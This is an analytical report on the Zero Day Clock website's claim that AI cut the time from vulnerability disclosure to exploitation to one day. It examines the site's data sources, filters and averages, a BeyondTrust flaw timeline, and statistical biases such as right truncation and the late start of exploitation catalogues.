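# The Zero Day Clock and the claim that AI has cut the time to exploit a software flaw to one day

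## What happens between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first attack?

The Zero Day Clock is a public website that tracks how soon attackers exploit newly published software flaws. Sergej Epp, of the security company Sysdig, started it in early 2026. That May, news outlets widely reported its figures as showing that artificial intelligence had cut this time from about a year to one day. To judge that claim, readers need to know something about what happens to a flaw before and after it is published, and who records the dates.

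A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should not allow, such as reading another person's files or running commands on a company's server. An exploit is the code or method the attacker uses to do this.

### The life of a vulnerability

In the simplest case, a programmer introduces the flaw by mistake and it goes unnoticed in the product, sometimes for years. A researcher finds it and reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The vendor confirms the report and writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. It then releases the patch along with a public warning. Other people study the warning and write exploits, and some of them carry out attacks. Meanwhile, customers install the patch at their own pace.

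In 2015 Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns named nine dates in the life cycle of a software flaw, from its introduction to the installation of the fix, and observed that vendors seldom publish them. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), from Luxembourg's national computer incident response centre, covers 3,758 vulnerabilities with some evidence of exploitation. None had a public date for the report to the vendor, and only 590 had a dated patch. The 2015 list includes the publication of an exploit but not the first observed attack, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had to add that date.

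Real cases often depart from this order. Attackers may find the flaw before any researcher does. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, has noted that some vendors release the patch first and delay the formal identifier to give customers more time to update. The delay gives limited protection, since a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out the flaw from what changed. Sometimes exploit code is public before any patch exists. For flaws published between 2017 and 2020, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that in these cases attacks started 98 days earlier on average and organisations took about 10 days longer to fix the flaw.

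A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix or a public warning exists, so defenders have zero days to prepare. An n-day is one they use after it has become public. Publishers define the cutoff differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking attackers, counts a flaw as a zero-day if exploitation came before a public patch. The Clock instead uses the date the flaw's formal identifier appears. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on Monday, attackers strike on Wednesday and the identifier appears on Friday. Google would count the flaw as an n-day, while the Clock would count it as a zero-day.

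### Who keeps the dates

A flaw's formal identifier is its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, launched the CVE list in September 1999 with 321 entries. The copy that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used in November 2026 held 418,263. Each identifier contains a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-1731. An organisation, often the vendor, can reserve a number while the flaw is still secret and publish the record later, so the year in the identifier is not always the year of disclosure.

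The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the government's standards institute, NIST, adds information to each CVE record, mainly a severity score out of 10 and a structured list of the affected products and versions. This helps a company work out whether it has a problem, but not whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

To find out which flaws attackers have already used, defenders turn to catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). The best known belongs to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. When CISA lists a flaw, a standing directive requires federal civilian agencies to fix it, while CISA urges everyone else to do so, as Expert Insights' *CISA Adds BeyondTrust Flaw To KEV As Exploitation Begins Within 24 Hours* (2026) explains. Other organisations keep catalogues with their own sources and rules for what to include.

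The date on which a catalogue lists a flaw can be long after the first attack. CISA opened its catalogue on 3 November 2021 with 287 vulnerabilities, which all received that listing date regardless of when attackers first used them. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could assign, 2,401 were catalogue listing dates. Only 875 were first-hand detections, nearly all from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. Microsoft patched CVE-2024-43468, a flaw in its Configuration Manager, in October 2024, but CISA did not list it until February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Observe In-the-Wild Exploitation of BeyondTrust CVSS 9.9 Vulnerability* (2026). The listing date does not show when in those sixteen months the first attack came. VulnCheck, a company with its own KEV catalogue, keeps separate dates for a flaw's first public mention,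 its CVE publication and the first public evidence of exploitation.

### An exploit is not an attack

Researchers often publish a proof of concept, which is code meant to show that a vulnerability is real. It may work on a test machine but fail against a live target. Even when it works, it may not have been used to break in. An attack is observed only when someone uses an exploit against a real system and someone else notices.

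Few disclosed flaws get public exploit code, and probably far fewer are attacked. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that about 4.1% of CVEs had public exploit code within a year. Google's analysts saw attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The two figures come from different periods and data, so their ratio means little. Not every attack depends on published code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated public exploit for 36% of the exploited vulnerabilities they studied, though their sources would have missed some exploits.

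Counting the publication of exploit code as an attack can badly distort measurements of how soon attacks begin. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, one data feed had recorded every entry in Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, as an observed attack. The error affected 2,225 of 5,620 exploitation dates, or 40%. After they corrected it, the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

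### One flaw in dates: CVE-2026-1731

BeyondTrust sells software that lets a company's technical staff control its computers remotely. An attacker who takes over such a system gains much of that control. Chinese hackers used an earlier flaw in the same product to breach the US Treasury in late 2024.

On 31 January 2026, an AI research agent built by the security company Hacktron found another flaw, according to Intel 471's *CVE-2026-1731* (2026). The agent used variant analysis, which looks for close relatives of known flaws. The flaw let anyone who could reach a BeyondTrust server over the internet run commands on it without logging in, and BeyondTrust rated it 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Hacktron's founders, Jaiswal and Pedhapati, write in *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust* (2026) that BeyondTrust confirmed the flaw the day they reported it.

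BeyondTrust (2026) had patched all the systems it hosts for customers by 2 February, four days before it publicly disclosed the flaw. The CVE record appeared on the evening of 6 February, under a number reserved on 31 January, and the NVD listed it that evening. Customers who run the software on their own machines had to install the patch themselves unless they received automatic updates. Hacktron counted about 8,500 self-hosted systems reachable from the internet. Jaiswal and Pedhapati withheld the technical details to give these customers time to patch, and warned that exploitation was "straightforward".

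Help Net Security reported on 9 February that there was still no sign of an attack. The next day a proof of concept appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the security company Rapid7 (2026) published a full technical analysis. Within 24 hours GreyNoise (2026), which runs sensors across the internet, detected scanning for vulnerable BeyondTrust systems, 86% of it from a single IP address. Scanning is preparation for an attack, so counting it as exploitation makes the measured time to exploit too short.

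Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts saw one group exploit the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups do so within seven. The intruders stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency. CISA listed the flaw on 13 February and gave federal agencies until 16 February to fix it. It later noted that ransomware gangs were also using the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

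BeyondTrust then complicated the story. In an updated advisory, which The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Flaw Used for Web Shells, Backdoors, and Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes, the company dated the first exploitation attempts to 31 January, when "anomalous activity" had shown up on a single customer system. That is six days before disclosure, and the same day on which Hacktron found the flaw. One odd signal on one machine is thin evidence of an attacker, but a database that accepts the vendor's date will record a zero-day. The time to exploit for this one flaw therefore depends on the event that the person counting chooses:

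| Event taken as the first attack | Date in 2026 | Days after CVE publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous activity that BeyondTrust later reported | 31 January | −6 |
| First group that Google saw | by 10 February | 4 at most |
| Start of exploitation in SecurityWeek's account | 10 or 11 February | 4 or 5 |
| CISA's KEV listing | 13 February | 7 |

The public database GCVE (2026) even carries 13 February, the day of CISA's listing, in a field with the name "First Seen".

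Later that year, attackers exploited a second flaw in the same product, CVE-2026-102764, before a patch was available. They had been using it since late August when BeyondTrust told customers to patch it in mid-October, according to BleepingComputer's *BeyondTrust patches zero-day exploited in attacks since August* (2026), so customers had no patch to install for roughly seven weeks. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese APT Exploited BeyondTrust Vulnerability as Zero-Day*, names the attackers as Armory Castle, a Chinese group. With CVE-2026-1731, by contrast, BeyondTrust saw exploitation only on self-hosted systems that lacked the patch on 9 February, three days after the announcement.

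### Why the mean and the median differ

Any single figure for many flaws is an average of waits that differ enormously. Householder and colleagues studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164. The median wait for that code was two days, and the mean was 91 days.

Both numbers are correct. They differ because most exploits appear very quickly, while a few appear months or years later and raise the mean far above the median. If nine imaginary flaws had waits of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 10, 60 and 742 days, the median, or middle value, would be 2 days. The mean would be 91 days (819 divided by nine), and a single flaw would account for 742 of those 819 days. Without that flaw, the mean would drop below 10 days and the median to 1.5. A writer who wants a dramatic number can pick either one, and one publisher's mean can't be meaningfully compared with another's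 median.

Zero-days can also make the average wait misleading, because their waits are negative. If one flaw is attacked 300 days before disclosure and another 300 days after, their mean wait is zero, even though neither was attacked near its disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report flaws attacked before disclosure separately from those attacked after it.

### Measurements before 2021

Researchers have been timing disclosures, patches and attacks for a quarter of a century. William Arbaugh and two colleagues proposed a life-cycle model for vulnerabilities in 2000 and applied it to three cases. Stefan Frei and colleagues later used about 27,000 vulnerabilities to measure how far apart exploits and patches appeared. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks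 had run for between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days, and their volume rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. Some waits were already short by 2014. Lemos (2014) reported in *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds* that the company Recorded Future had examined 188 exploited vulnerabilities and concluded that defenders typically had less than eight days to patch.

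## What did the Zero Day Clock report, and how does it calculate its figure?

In May 2026, the Zero Day Clock reported that the average time from disclosure to exploitation was just over a day for that year's flaws, down from nearly a year for flaws from 2021. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* repeated these figures and attributed the drop to AI. It also reported that zero-days had risen from 31% to 73.2% of exploited flaws in five years, and included the Zero Day Clock's forecasts that the average would fall to one hour in 2027 and eventually to one minute.

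The article described the Clock's measurements loosely. The Clock starts counting when the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes a record of a flaw, which can be months after a researcher or an attacker found it. The article described the gap as starting at discovery, but the Clock has no discovery dates. The Clock's zero-days also include flaws first exploited on the day of publication, whereas the article described zero-days as flaws that criminals were using before any official word came out.

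### Who runs the site and who signed it

Sergej Epp is chief information security officer at Sysdig, which sells security software for cloud systems. Sysdig's monthly bulletin, *Security briefing* (Morin, 2026), dates the site's publication to 4 March 2026. The site has charts, an essay on the history of the problem, ten demands addressed mainly to governments and software makers, and a page of supporters.

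Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* lists more than a hundred people, with a quotation from each. They include Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering at Google; the security writer Bruce Schneier; Jeff Moss, who founded the DEF CON and Black Hat hacker conferences; and George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike. Many others run or fund companies that sell security products. The signatories are individuals, most listed with an employer's name, although Tom's Hardware wrote that nearly every major technology and security company had signed.

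Jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock* that the signatories signed the list of demands. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database that competes with the Clock's sources, and likes the idea of the project but not its data. A signature in support of the demands is not evidence that the signatory checked the dates. One signatory, Patrick Garrity, works for VulnCheck, the company that supplies most of those dates.

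Some of the Clock's signatories helped spread its figure. On 14 April 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and the Cloud Security Alliance released an emergency briefing for security chiefs, put together over a weekend by more than 60 contributors. SANS Institute (2026) announced the briefing and cited the Clock for a mean time to exploit of less than one day, down from 2.3 years in 2019, though the Clock's site gives the 2.3-year figure for 2018. The briefing's lead author, Gadi Evron, his co-author Rob Lee, and several contributors, including Schneier and Adkins, are signatories of the Clock. The briefing therefore repeats the Clock's finding and adds no separate support for it.

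### How the headline moved

The figure for 2026 changed every few weeks. Jericho saw 1.6 days in the second week of March. Two weeks later, Grimes (2026), in *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock*, found it under two days, with zero-days above 67%. In April, Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* reported under 20 hours and also referred readers to a critic who doubted that the data were relevant. *Zero Day Clock*, an unsigned wiki entry from the same spring, recorded 9 hours. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the project's guide to reproducing its numbers, gives 2.4 days in a table that accompanies an audit of 11 May. By August the average had fallen below zero, according to Gerlach (2026), *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, on the blog of StackHawk, which sells security testing.

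| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Mean time to exploit for 2026 | Zero-day share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Jericho | 1.6 days | not given |
| 26 March | Grimes | under 2 days | over 67% |
| April | Help Net Security | under 20 hours | not given |
| Spring | Wiki entry *Zero Day Clock* | 9 hours | not given |
| 11 May | Zero Day Clock (audit) | 2.4 days | 68% |
| May | Tom's Hardware | just over a day | 73.2% |
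| 21 August | Gerlach | −23 hours | not given |

An average of −23 hours puts the first sign of exploitation almost a day before publication.

Much of this movement probably comes from small numbers. The May audit had only 44 exploited flaws for 2026. If 30 of 41 flaws are zero-days, the share is 73.2%, and adding three flaws that were not zero-days lowers it to 68%, which is the other published share. The mean is just as sensitive. After the site removes the extremes, about 40 flaws remain, and with a mean of 2.4 days their waits total about 96 days. One more flaw with a wait of 60 days would raise the mean to 3.8 days.

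The figures for earlier years varied much less. Gerlach's averages for 2018 to 2025 match those in the May table almost exactly, and only the 2026 figure differs. The wiki's series from the spring is slightly higher for most years. For 2021 it gives 10.8 months, while the May table gives 304 days, or about 10 months, and both fit the phrase "nearly a year".

### From a published flaw to a number of days

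The project described its method most fully in June 2026. It takes every flaw in the NVD whose CVE identifier has a year of 2018 or later, about 235,000 in all. It treats a flaw as disclosed when the NVD published its record, and does not use the date of the patch.

The site then keeps only the flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue or VulnCheck's larger one, which leaves about 3,500. It drops the other 98.5%, for which nobody has confirmed an attack. A company that receives notice of 200 new flaws should expect about three ever to enter the Clock's data, if its software is typical. The average wait describes only those three and doesn't help the company predict which they will be. Writers easily overlook this selection. Grimes, for example, wrote in one sentence that half of "announced vulnerabilities" in 2024 were zero-days, but the site's figure was about half of the exploited ones.

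The Zero Day Clock takes 74% of its exploitation dates from VulnCheck's KEV catalogue. VulnCheck's analysts confirm attacks using the Shadowserver Foundation's honeypots, GreyNoise's sensors and vendors' advisories. Another 7% of the dates come from CISA's catalogue, where the site uses the date CISA listed the flaw.

The remaining 19% come from XDB, VulnCheck's database of public exploit code. A flaw listed there must also be in a KEV catalogue to enter the Clock's data. Good exploitation dates are scarce for flaws older than CISA's catalogue, so for those published before 2022 the site falls back on the date when exploit code appeared. If the 19% applies to all 3,515 flaws in the May table, it amounts to about 670. The cohorts of 2018 to 2021, the exploited flaws whose identifiers carry those years, total 1,413. So nearly half of the waits in those years may end when someone publishes exploit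 code, while waits in later years end with a report of an attack or a catalogue listing.

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

*time to exploit = date of first exploitation signal − date of NVD publication*

The two dates differ in precision. The NVD records the time of publication, but both KEV catalogues record only the day, which the site treats as midnight at the start of that day. If the NVD publishes a flaw at 8 p.m. on Monday and VulnCheck dates the first exploitation to Tuesday, the site calculates a wait of four hours, even if the attack happened at 11 p.m. on Tuesday, 27 hours after publication. An error of up to a day makes little difference to the 2018 mean of 830 days, but much more to a headline figure of 9 or 20 hours.

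### The five filters and the averages

Before averaging, the project applies five rules:

1. It discards exploitation dates before 2010, which it treats as default values that databases fill in when they have no real date.
2. It discards any flaw whose exploitation came more than 180 days before publication.
3. It groups flaws by the year in the CVE identifier, because the NVD sometimes republishes old records with new dates.
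4. If the exploitation date has no time of day and falls on the day of publication, it sets the wait to zero.
5. It leaves out identifiers from before 2018, for which it considers the data too sparse.

The fourth rule corrects an error caused by the midnight timestamps. Without it, a flaw published at 3 p.m. and listed as exploited the same day would have a wait of minus 15 hours. The rule makes the mean more accurate but does not change the zero-day share, because the site counts a wait of exactly zero as a zero-day.

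The second rule is harder to defend. The project justifies it by saying that organisations sometimes assign an identifier long after the event, which creates huge negative waits. The project also says that real zero-day campaigns occur 30 to 90 days before publication. Yet in the 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, attackers had used zero-days for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The rule would delete a genuine case of that length. No similar limit applies to late exploitation, so a flaw first exploited six years after publication stays in. By itself, the rule makes the mean longer and the zero-day share smaller, which works against the project's own message.

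For each year, the site then calculates the median wait, a "10% trimmed mean" and the zero-day share. For the trimmed mean, it removes the shortest 5% and the longest 5% of waits and averages the rest, but in a year with 20 flaws or fewer it uses the ordinary mean. The zero-day share is the percentage of flaws with a wait of zero or less.

### A worked example

Imagine a year with 24 exploited flaws. One has an exploitation date of 1 January 1970, a typical database default, so the first rule removes it. Another was exploited 400 days before publication, so the second rule removes that too. The remaining 22 have these waits in days:

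−60, −12, −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 15, 30, 45, 90, 180, 365, 1,200

The median of the 22 waits is 1.5 days, halfway between the eleventh value (1) and the twelfth (2). For the trimmed mean, 5% of 22 is 1.1, which rounds to one flaw removed from each end. Without the −60 and the 1,200, the other 20 waits total 733 days, so the trimmed mean is 36.7 days. The ordinary mean of all 22 is 85.1 days. Nine of the 22 waits are zero or less, so the zero-day share is 41%, although only three of those nine flaws were exploited before the day of publication.

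Had the project kept the flaw exploited 400 days early, the trimmed mean would be 32.0 days and the zero-day share 43%.

Of these two averages, the headline of May 2026 used the trimmed mean, while the project's historical essay uses the median.

### The yearly figures

*Methodology* gives these results for the real data:

| Year in CVE identifier | Median (days) | Trimmed mean (days) | Zero-day share | Exploited flaws |
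|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 273 |
| 2019 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 295 |
| 2020 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 359 |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 486 |
| 2022 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 450 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% | 44 |

The median fell earlier than the mean. For the flaws of 2023, the median was down to 5.3 days, while the mean was still 127 days. In 2025, at least half of the exploited flaws had a wait of zero or less, but enough slow cases remained to keep the mean at three weeks. Both averages are close to zero only for 2026, which has 44 flaws and only a few months in which to observe them.

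The medians also limit how many of the "zero-days" could have been exploited before publication. If the 2026 median is exactly zero, at most 21 of the 44 flaws can have a negative wait, so at least nine of the 30 "zero-days" must have had their first recorded exploitation on the day of publication. Some of those attacks may have begun before the record appeared and others after it, but the dates don't include a time of day, so the two can't be separated. Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse* states that attackers exploited most of the flaws of 2025 before disclosure, but the median for that year is also zero, so flaws exploited before publication can't be a majority. The table supports the weaker statement that most were exploited before publication or on the same day.

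The audit of 11 May found no discrepancies. The project says "an independent agent with no prior project context" carried it out, which could describe an AI program. The agent checked that the number of flaws was about right, that the rules had been followed, and that the medians, means and shares matched the values the project expected. This is evidence that the arithmetic is sound and that others can repeat it. The audit did not check whether the exploitation dates were correct.

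Older versions of the series give somewhat different figures. The essay gives a median of 84 days for 2021, 6.36 days for 2023 and 4 hours for 2024, while the table gives 68 days, 5.3 days and half a day. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by one of the signatories, reported a zero-day share of 16.1% for 2018 from an early version of the site, compared with 19% in the table. The newsletter said the dataset contained 3,515 flaws, the same total as in the May table, so the project seems to have changed its rules or its dates rather than only added flaws. These revisions don't change the general direction of the series.

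### What changed between February and June

In February 2026, a month before the launch, Zero Day Clock used a quite different method. It said it measured the time from disclosure to the "first working exploit", and it covered every flaw with a known exploit, whether or not anyone had used that exploit in an attack. It stopped counting at the earliest date from any of its exploit sources. One source was a collection of proofs of concept on GitHub, for which the site used the date someone had created the repository, the folder that holds the code. The site conceded at the time that a proof of concept is not the same as a usable weapon, but argued that it "marks the start of the exploitation timeline".

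CVE-2026-1731, the BeyondTrust flaw whose record appeared on 6 February, shows the effect of the change. A proof of concept reached GitHub on 10 February, so the February method would have ended the wait by then, after about four days at most. The June method no longer counts the GitHub date, so the wait would end with CISA's listing on 13 February, after about a week, unless VulnCheck had recorded exploitation earlier.

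The project had removed GitHub code from the calculation by the second week of March, when Jericho quoted a note saying so, but it had not yet updated its definitions to match. Jericho found that the front page defined time to exploit as ending with "confirmed exploitation", while the page of signatories had it ending when a confirmed exploit "becomes available". By June, both descriptions referred to exploitation in real attacks, and the project used XDB, previously one of three "trusted sources", only to fill in missing dates.

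The project also changed how it counted zero-days. In February it counted only negative waits, although a same-day entry in CISA's catalogue would often have come out negative anyway because of the midnight timestamps. In June it explicitly included waits of zero. It also corrected its description of VulnCheck's KEV dates, which it had listed in February as precise to the second, to say that they give only the day.

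These changes made the Clock a better measure of attacks. They also mean that its February and May figures measure different things, although both were called "time to exploit".

### AI is not in the data

The calculation uses an identifier, a publication date and an exploitation date for each flaw. It includes no information about who attacked, how they obtained the exploit or whether they used AI, so the data can show that the gap between publication and exploitation shrank, but not why.

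*The Collapse* sets the medians beside milestones in AI. For 2024, it lists an experiment in which Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois gave the language model GPT-4 descriptions of known flaws, and the model exploited 87% of them. Later that year, Google's AI system Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in the database software SQLite. The paper also lists more than 500 serious flaws that Anthropic's Claude had found in open-source programs by February 2026.

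The order of events fits this explanation poorly, at least for the median. By the essay's figures, the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 in 2021 and 6.36 in 2023, so more than 99% of the decline came among flaws numbered before 2024. The first entry in which an AI system writes exploits for known flaws is from 2024. The earlier AI entries cover a 2016 hacking tournament between machines and the founding of a research community in 2018, and neither involves criminals using AI.

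The mean is more consistent with AI having an effect, because it fell from 127 days for 2023 to 2.4 days for 2026, while AI systems were improving quickly. But the data are least complete for these years, and the project warns that exploitation nobody has detected yet biases the recent values downward.

### The site in September 2026

By September the front page had changed emphasis, describing Zero Day Clock as "a public scoreboard for vulnerability management and exploitation". It opened with two counts for the first eight months of the year: 57,883 published flaws, and 674 flaws that a catalogue had listed as exploited for the first time. The page carried a warning under the second count that its dates show when a catalogue listed a flaw, not when exploitation began.

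The 674 flaws in the September count can't be compared with the 44 in the May table, because the September count covers more of the year and draws on additional catalogues, including a European one. It also dates flaws by when they were listed, so a flaw from 2019 that first entered a catalogue in 2026 is included in the 674 but would appear under 2019 in the May table.

The choice of date affects the zero-day figures too. Another chart on the September page showed 485 exploited flaws at its latest point. A catalogue had listed 134 of them (28%) on or before the day the CVE record appeared, compared with 68% in May. The most likely reason for the difference is that this chart, like the opening count, goes by the date of listing. If so, it includes many old flaws that were first listed as exploited only recently, and these can't be zero-days by this definition.

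The new page was more careful in other respects. The project asked readers never to divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones, because more organisations can now issue identifiers, which raises the second number for reasons unrelated to attacks. However, the project had calculated its own 1.5% this way in June, and a chart of severity scores on the September page still used rates per 10,000 published flaws. For that chart, the project allowed the same 90 days for attacks on each year's flaws, so that old and new years could be compared fairly. A chart of the technologies under attack began in 2021 because the project judged earlier catalogue coverage "not comparable", whereas the series behind the May headline had begun in 2018.

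The page also said that the internet-facing honeypots behind one of its charts had recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws in the KEV catalogue. They had recorded attacks on 45% of the catalogue's flaws in network devices, 2% of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple's products. Shadowserver runs these honeypots, and VulnCheck's analysts use them, among other sources, to confirm exploitation.

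The menu still linked to *The Collapse* and the ten demands. The French-language site DCOD recommended the Clock on 19 September in *Zero Day Clock* (2026). It described a dashboard that plots each catalogued flaw since 2021 as a point, and considered it most useful to security teams for following the growing volume of flaws. Its headline still introduced the Clock as a way to measure time to exploit.

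## Would the figure fall even if attackers had not become faster?

Yes, and it would fall a long way for the most recent years. The Zero Day Clock averages the time to exploit only over flaws that attackers have already exploited, and they have had far less time to exploit a flaw from 2026 than one from 2018. On simple assumptions, this difference alone can reduce the average from more than a year to four days. It does not readily explain the steep fall among flaws from 2018 to 2023. Two strong candidates for that fall are the late start of the exploitation catalogues and a real gain in attackers' speed.

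### Why a young cohort shows only short waits

The Clock's yearly table accompanies an audit of 11 May 2026. A flaw published on 1 January 2026 was 130 days old by then, so no 2026 flaw could have a recorded wait of more than 130 days, while a flaw from 2018 had been public for about eight years. If attackers first exploit a flaw 200 days after its publication in February 2026, it will enter the data in August or September and raise the 2026 average then, but it is missing from the data in May.

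Statisticians call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) uses the term for samples that include only cases in which the event has already happened. Its example is people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within five. People who fell ill later therefore show a shorter average time to death, even if the disease killed at the same speed throughout.

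The error from truncation can be large enough to matter in practice. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the time from infection to symptoms in early 2020 that rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 days when researchers corrected for truncation. The correction would have lengthened the quarantine supported by the estimate from 10 days to 14.

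Truncation does little to distort an average over a whole epidemic near its end, because most cases are old by then. It distorts comparisons between early and late cases much more, as *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out. The headline about the Clock relies on such a comparison, between the flaws of 2021 and those of 2026.

The project lists the problem among its limitations as right-censoring, a related but milder condition. Censored data still include the unfinished cases, each recorded as having lasted at least a certain number of days. The Clock leaves out every flaw without confirmed exploitation, so its data are truncated.

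### An illustration with attackers of constant speed

The following calculation, which is original to this report and uses invented numbers, illustrates how much of the fall truncation could produce. It is not a model from the Clock or its critics. In every year, 20% of the flaws that attackers will ever exploit are first exploited on or before the day of publication. For the other 80%, the wait from publication to first attack follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 days, so the chance of a first attack on any given day stays the same while a flaw remains unexploited. To keep the arithmetic simple, all of a year's flaws are published at mid-year, except those of 2026, which are published on 7 March.

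Let W be the number of days from publication to 11 May 2026. The share of a year's eventual cases that is visible on that day is then:

*observed share = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − e^(−W/1000))*

For 2025, W is 314 days and the observed share is 0.416. Zero-days, the flaws exploited by publication day, make up 0.2 of that 0.416, or 48%. The median is at half of 0.416, or 0.208, which is just past the zero-days and corresponds to 10 days. For 2026, W is 65 days and only a quarter of the eventual cases are visible. Four out of five of the visible cases are zero-days, so the median is zero.

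The next table compares the results with the Zero Day Clock's. Waits are in days, and the trimmed means use the Clock's trimming rule.

| Year | Median: illustration | Median: Clock | Trimmed mean: illustration | Trimmed mean: Clock | Zero-day share: illustration | Zero-day share: Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 426 | 771 | 590 | 830 | 21% | 19% |
| 2021 | 343 | 68 | 454 | 304 | 23% | 31% |
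| 2023 | 222 | 5.3 | 293 | 127 | 28% | 42% |
| 2024 | 129 | 0.5 | 186 | 53 | 34% | 48% |
| 2025 | 10 | 0.0 | 69 | 21 | 48% | 54% |
| 2026 | 0 | 0.0 | 4 | 2.4 | 80% | 68% |

The attackers in the illustration never become faster, but the trimmed mean still falls from 454 days for 2021 to 4 days for 2026, and the zero-day share rises from 23% to 80%. News reports based their conclusion about AI on changes of about this size.

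The illustration matches the Clock poorly in the middle of the table. For flaws from 2023, the Clock's median had dropped to 5.3 days, but the illustration gives 222. Truncation has a limited effect on those flaws because attackers had almost three years to exploit them. If waits are exponentially distributed, the steep fall before 2023 must have another cause.

A different fixed pattern of waits comes much closer. Suppose attackers exploit 20% of flaws by publication day, another 15% after ten days on average, and the remaining 65% at an even rate over eight years. The medians for the same six years are then 649, 101, 9, 4, 0.7 and 0 days, not far from the Clock's. This pattern requires as many flaws to be first attacked in their seventh year as in their second. Attackers seem unlikely to behave that way, but catalogues that list old flaws years late could quite plausibly produce the pattern.

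### Counting zero-days

The zero-day counts in the Clock's table provide one check that depends much less on truncation. Attackers exploit a zero-day on or before the day it is published, so the count for a year should be nearly complete soon after the year ends, apart from cases that nobody has yet detected or dated.

Multiplying the table's zero-day shares by its totals gives about 52 zero-days for 2018, 151 for 2021, 212 for 2023, 298 for 2024 and 261 for 2025. The count for 2026 so far is 30, a pace of about 84 a year. So the number of zero-days fell after 2024, while their share rose from 48% in 2024 to 68% in 2026. The share rose because the slower cases had not yet appeared in the table, which has 322 of them for 2024 and 14 for 2026.

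Truncation cannot explain the earlier rise, when recorded zero-days almost doubled between 2021 and 2024. The number of published flaws also nearly doubled in that time, from 21,950 to 40,704, according to *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog*, a study of CISA's list by the network security company Aviatrix. More software flaws, more thorough recording and more capable attackers could each have contributed.

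Truncation alone does not easily explain a later reading of the Clock either. Under the first illustration's assumptions, the 2026 trimmed mean should have risen to about 13 days by 21 August as slower cases came in. StackHawk's blog reported it as −23 hours. The average can be negative only if some flaws have exploitation dates well before publication. The new cases may have included several such flaws, or the project may have changed its data, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

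### Catalogues that started late

CISA opened its catalogue on 3 November 2021, so no flaw has an earlier listing date. Where the Clock relies on that date, a flaw published in mid-2018 has a wait of at least 1,221 days. The minimum is 856 days for mid-2019, 490 for mid-2020 and 125 for mid-2021. Flaws published from 2022 onwards have no such minimum. The minimum therefore falls by about a year with each later year of publication, regardless of how fast attackers are.

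Suppose attackers exploited one flaw on 11 July 2018 and another in the spring of 2026, each ten days after publication. The attackers would have been equally fast. But if CISA listed the older flaw on the day its catalog opened and the newer one two days after the attack, the recorded waits from publication to listing would be 1,221 days and 12 days.

CISA took more than a year to work through the backlog. Aviatrix counted 555 flaws that the agency added in 2022. Some had been public since 2010, and the median time between publication and listing was 1,484 days. For flaws listed in 2023, the median was 15 days. Other catalogues have also added old cases in bulk. In the Luxembourg study, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 1,041 of their exploitation dates fell on days when someone had listed or imported a large batch.

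How much this distorts the Clock depends mostly on which VulnCheck date it uses, because VulnCheck supplies most of its dates. The Clock's reproducibility guide specifies the "date added" field for CISA but does not specify a field for VulnCheck. If the Clock uses the date VulnCheck added each flaw, the late start affects most of the early waits. If it uses the date of the first public evidence, the effect is smaller, though evidence from 2018 is still scarcer than evidence from 2026. VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* uses the date of addition as the end of the wait in its own charts.

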